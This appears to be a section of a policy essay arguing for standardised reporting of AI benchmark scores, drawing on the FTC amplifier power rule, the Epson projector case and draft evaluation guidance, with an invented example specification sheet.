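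The order also shows the limits of correcting claims in court. Epson commissioned its tests in July 2016, the BL20 was an Amazon best seller that autumn, and the order came in April 2017. An AI developer would probably have replaced its model within those nine months. The order was preliminary, meant to hold only until a trial. It covered one of about 30 iRULU projectors, because Epson had given evidence about only that one, and the court declined to make iRULU notify earlier customers.

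### Amplifier ratings

A regulator can set one rule for every seller, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did for home audio amplifiers in 1974. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024), which amends that rule, recounts that the industry had been trying and failing to agree on a meaningful standard since the mid-1950s. Manufacturers tested under whatever conditions they liked, so buyers couldn't use the advertised watts to compare brands.

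The 1974 rule fixed some test conditions. For example, the room had to be at least 25 °C, so manufacturers couldn't cool an amplifier to make it run harder than it would at home. But the rule let sellers choose three important conditions as long as they disclosed them: the load's impedance (roughly, the loudspeaker's electrical resistance), the frequency range and the amount of distortion.

The load and the distortion limit can each change an amplifier's power rating a great deal. In one of the FTC's examples, the same amplifier delivers 215 watts into 8 ohms, 350 into 4 ohms and 550 into 2 ohms. In another, an amplifier delivers 20 watts if the tester stops at 0.5% distortion and 30 watts at 5%. In both examples only the test conditions change, as when a tester allows an AI model more attempts.

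In 2000 the FTC stopped requiring these disclosures in media advertising but kept them for brochures and specification sheets. Two decades later, its staff found dozens of cases in which sellers advertised the same equipment with very different power figures, and traced the differences to the test conditions. The FTC concluded that disclosure was unlikely to prevent deception, because most buyers don't understand the conditions and would need complex calculations to compare two ratings. Its staff looked for research showing that consumers can make good use of highly technical disclosures and found none.

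If AI developers only disclose their test conditions, buyers still can't compare scores obtained under different conditions. AI buyers are often better informed than people shopping for a stereo, and many employ engineers who read footnotes. But even an engineer has no formula for converting a score at Max effort in one scaffold into a score at High effort in another. The engineer can learn from the footnote that the test conditions differ, but somebody still has to run the test again to get comparable scores.

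Since August 2024, any seller who advertises an amplifier's power has had to state its output into 8 ohms across the whole range of human hearing, 20 Hz to 20 kHz, with no more than 1% distortion and noise. The amplifier must first run at full rated power for five minutes. The seller must label the result "FTC Power Output Rating" and show it more prominently than any other power figure.

Sellers may still add a second rating from another well-known method. They have to label it "This rating was not tested under the FTC standard", without a footnote or an asterisk. The lettering can't be bold or more than two-thirds as tall as the main rating's. This is much like SPEC's base and peak results, with added rules on typography. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could still publish a majority-vote score, but in smaller type than the single-attempt score.

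The FTC changed its plan twice after objections. It had proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%, but raised it to 1% after a commenter pointed out that every vacuum-tube amplifier reviewed by the magazine Stereophile in the previous ten years would have failed. It had also wanted the second label to read "This rating does not meet the FTC standard", but chose more neutral wording after the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, argued that this would disparage accepted international methods. Neutral wording would also be sensible for AI results, because a score from a developer's own product may be more useful to a buyer than the standard score.

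The trade group also wanted manufacturers to choose the impedance and frequency range. The FTC refused, noting that manufacturers don't have to advertise power at all and that those who prefer other conditions can use the second rating.

The amended rule still has a weakness familiar from CRT projectors. When testing a multichannel amplifier, the tester need only run the front left and front right channels at full power. If all the channels share one power supply, the amplifier may be unable to deliver its rated watts per channel when every channel is playing. The FTC asked for evidence of how people use these amplifiers at home, received none and kept its earlier guidance.

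The biggest difficulty in copying this rule for AI is how long rulemaking takes. The FTC opened its review in December 2020, and the amendments took effect in August 2024. That November, the Washington Legal Foundation (2024), which campaigns against what it considers excessive regulation, was still objecting to the FTC's position that the new requirements covered amplifiers made before that date. Vals AI archived SWE-bench Verified only about two years after its release. If a regulator took almost four years to choose AI benchmarks, they might be too easy for the latest models by the time the rule took effect. A regulator could instead settle matters that change slowly, such as which score must come first and what a specification sheet must list, and let a technical body update the tests.

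### Reporting formats for AI tests

Several organisations have already drafted such lists. NIST published AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, as an initial draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It doesn't appear to have issued a final version. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the draft.

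The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, it asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. Researchers at Princeton University commented that accuracy is not enough and that NIST should also treat reliability as a main goal of evaluation. A buyer deciding how closely to check a model's work would want to know both its accuracy and its reliability.

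The International Network's guidance requires evaluators who adjust a prompt or setting between runs to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This would expose some selective reporting, because a reader could tell a first result from the best of twenty. Under the guidance, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but whether they also hold prompts and settings constant depends on the purpose of the test. The guidance's main limitation is that it leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, although agent tests now make up much of a typical launch table.

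*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, gives a shorter list: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact configuration of the model, and the uncertainty and limitations of the results. It also tells evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. That exception is necessary, since keeping the questions secret protects a test, but a developer could stretch it to cover the number of attempts, even though keeping that secret usually protects only the developer.

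STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, covers tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain what threat a test relates to, how they graded it, how hard they tried to elicit the ability, how people performed on the same tasks and how they interpreted the results. The human comparison is important because a score of 60% is much more worrying if specialists score 40% than if they score 90%. A related draft from NIST concerns uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.)

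Developers already follow parts of this advice. Anthropic gave the number of trials and the effort level for Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI disclosed that its scores for GPT-6 Astra were the highest achieved at any effort level. But these disclosures are voluntary, and developers, leaderboards and benchmark papers present results differently and often omit details readers need to interpret them. A shared format with one field for each test condition would make omissions easier to spot, since the field would be blank.

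### A specification sheet for an AI model

This sheet describes the performance of an invented model, Heron 2, on an invented programming benchmark. The reference model is an older, well-known model that the laboratory tested in the same way.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 2, release of 3 November 2026, the version on sale |
| Benchmark | RepairTest 3, 500 tasks in five equal categories |
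| Subset | 490 tasks; ten would not run on the tester's servers |
| **Base score** | **62.9%** (reference model: 58.0%) |
| Score if the ten missing tasks count as failures | 61.6% |
| Attempts | One per task in each run, without voting or selection |
| Runs | Four, all included in the average |
| Standard error | 1.8 points; 95% interval from 59.2% to 66.5% |
| Lowest acceptable repeat | 60% in one new run of the same tasks |
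| Scaffold | Open-source, version 4.1, the same for every model |
| Effort and budget | High; 2 million output tokens per task, a limit that 3% of attempts reached |
| Refusals | 6 in 1,960 attempts, counting as failures |
| Consistency | 215 tasks always solved, 155 sometimes, 120 never |
| Best category | Web pages, 78% (reference model: 71%) |
| Worst category | Databases, 41% (reference model: 52%) |
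| Cost | $2.10 per attempt; $3.34 per solved task |
| Peak score | 71%, from eight attempts at Max effort in the developer's own product, at $19 per task |
| Selection | Developer tried three versions, chose one and had it tested afresh |
| Other benchmarks | 14 run, 14 reported |
| Exposure to the test | Authors wrote the tasks after the model's training data ended |
| Tester | Outside laboratory; the developer paid but did not choose the settings |

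The lowest acceptable repeat plays the role of ISO's 80% floor. Someone who repeats the test with the same tasks doesn't have to allow for luck in the choice of tasks, only for differences between runs. In this example, the average variance between runs is 0.089 per task. The gap between the published average of four runs and one new run therefore has a standard error of

√(0.089 ÷ 490 × (1 + 1/4)) = 1.5 points

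A new run would fall below 60% only about three times in a hundred. If an outside tester got 55%, the cause would be something other than chance, perhaps a different provider, a change to the model or a mistake in the published figure. The floor is about 95% of the published score, tighter than the 80% for projectors. This is because every customer should get the same model, so there is no factory variation to allow for.

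The reference model makes the category scores useful. It scored 52% on the database tasks, so Heron 2's 41% probably reflects a real weakness. With about 98 tasks in the category and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the 11-point gap is roughly 2.6 standard errors. Companies that work mostly on databases should consider the older model, even though Heron 2 leads by almost five points overall.

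Buyers can also see that the peak score adds about eight points for nine times the price. That may be worthwhile for a fault that is holding up a whole company, but probably not for routine repairs.

Producing the sheet isn't expensive for a large developer. The 1,960 attempts cost about $4,100, so 14 benchmarks of similar size would cost under $60,000, plus staff time. A university group might not be able to afford that, but it could run each test once and publish the larger standard error.

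This table is too long for an advertisement, so the developer could advertise "62.9%, one attempt per task, independently tested" and link to the sheet. Following the amplifier rule, it could also print the 71% in smaller type with its own label.

A completed sheet can still mislead readers if the developer trained Heron 2 to suit the test's format, so a result on a second test of the same ability would help more than another row on the sheet.

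### Outside testers and auditors

Once a model is on sale, an outsider who can get the tasks and the scaffold can check much of this sheet cheaply. One run of the 490 tasks would cost about $1,030. If the tasks are secret, only the benchmark's owner or a trusted laboratory can run the check.

Repeating a test also requires the version that was tested. Anyone who kept a BL20 from 2017 could measure it today, allowing for wear, but an AI developer can withdraw a model or alter it under the same name. Developers should therefore keep each rated version available for a fixed period, perhaps a year.

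Government bodies are taking on more of this testing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme in which NIST tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. If NIST extends the programme, buyers would have scores that no developer had selected.

Other official tests are less useful to buyers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing hacking ability in August. But Wang (2026) notes in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not released the document, the metrics or the starting date. Officials may learn a lot from such tests, but buyers can't compare a launch table with unpublished results and metrics.

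An auditor with access to the developer's internal records could check the rows on selection and other benchmarks, which neither a buyer nor an outside laboratory can do. The auditor would only need to establish whether "14 run, 14 reported" is true, not whether the model is good.

Reuters reported on 3 December that six leading American developers had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. The reported commitments concern safety teams and internal controls. They do not clearly require an auditor to check the scores in a launch announcement, though a company could ask for this as an extra task.

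### Whether the law covers advertised scores

The new state laws on advanced AI are mainly about severe risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. That rule could cover a false claim that a model can't help with a major cyberattack, but it almost certainly doesn't cover an inflated score on office work or school mathematics.

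New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise deals with safety frameworks and incidents. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, under what the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a law on frontier AI safety. Neither law is known to cover ordinary capability scores in marketing. The EU Code's duties on elicitation are also about judging risk.

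General advertising law is more promising. Epson sued iRULU under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false or misleading claims about the qualities of any goods or services. There is no obvious reason an AI model would be exempt. According to the South Carolina court, a company that sues must show that an advertisement contains a false or misleading claim that matters to buyers, deceives or tends to deceive many of them, appears in interstate commerce, and harms the company.

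A literally true claim can still break this law if it is likely to mislead buyers. That could matter in a case like Llama 4 Maverick, where Meta promoted a Chatbot Arena score from a version that people couldn't download. Meta had called that version "experimental", so a court would have to decide whether the claim was still likely to mislead readers. A rival would also have to show harm. Epson could point to falling sales and estimated its loss at about $16 million, but it would be much harder to show that a customer chose an AI model because of one score.

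The Lanham Act doesn't let buyers sue for false advertising, but the FTC could act for them. Its amplifier rule rests on a general power to define deceptive practices, so the agency could presumably write a similar rule for AI scores, although the amplifier case suggests this would take years.

The harder problem is proving that a score is false. Epson could show that 2,600 lumens was wrong because there is an accepted way to measure a projector's light output. If a developer advertises 90% on a benchmark and a rival measures 80%, the developer can answer that it used a different prompt, more attempts or a better scaffold, and it may be right. The statement of accordance that ISO requires would remove most of this defence. A developer that had named a published procedure and the lowest score acceptable on a repeat test would have to explain why a rival who followed the same procedure measured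 a lower score.
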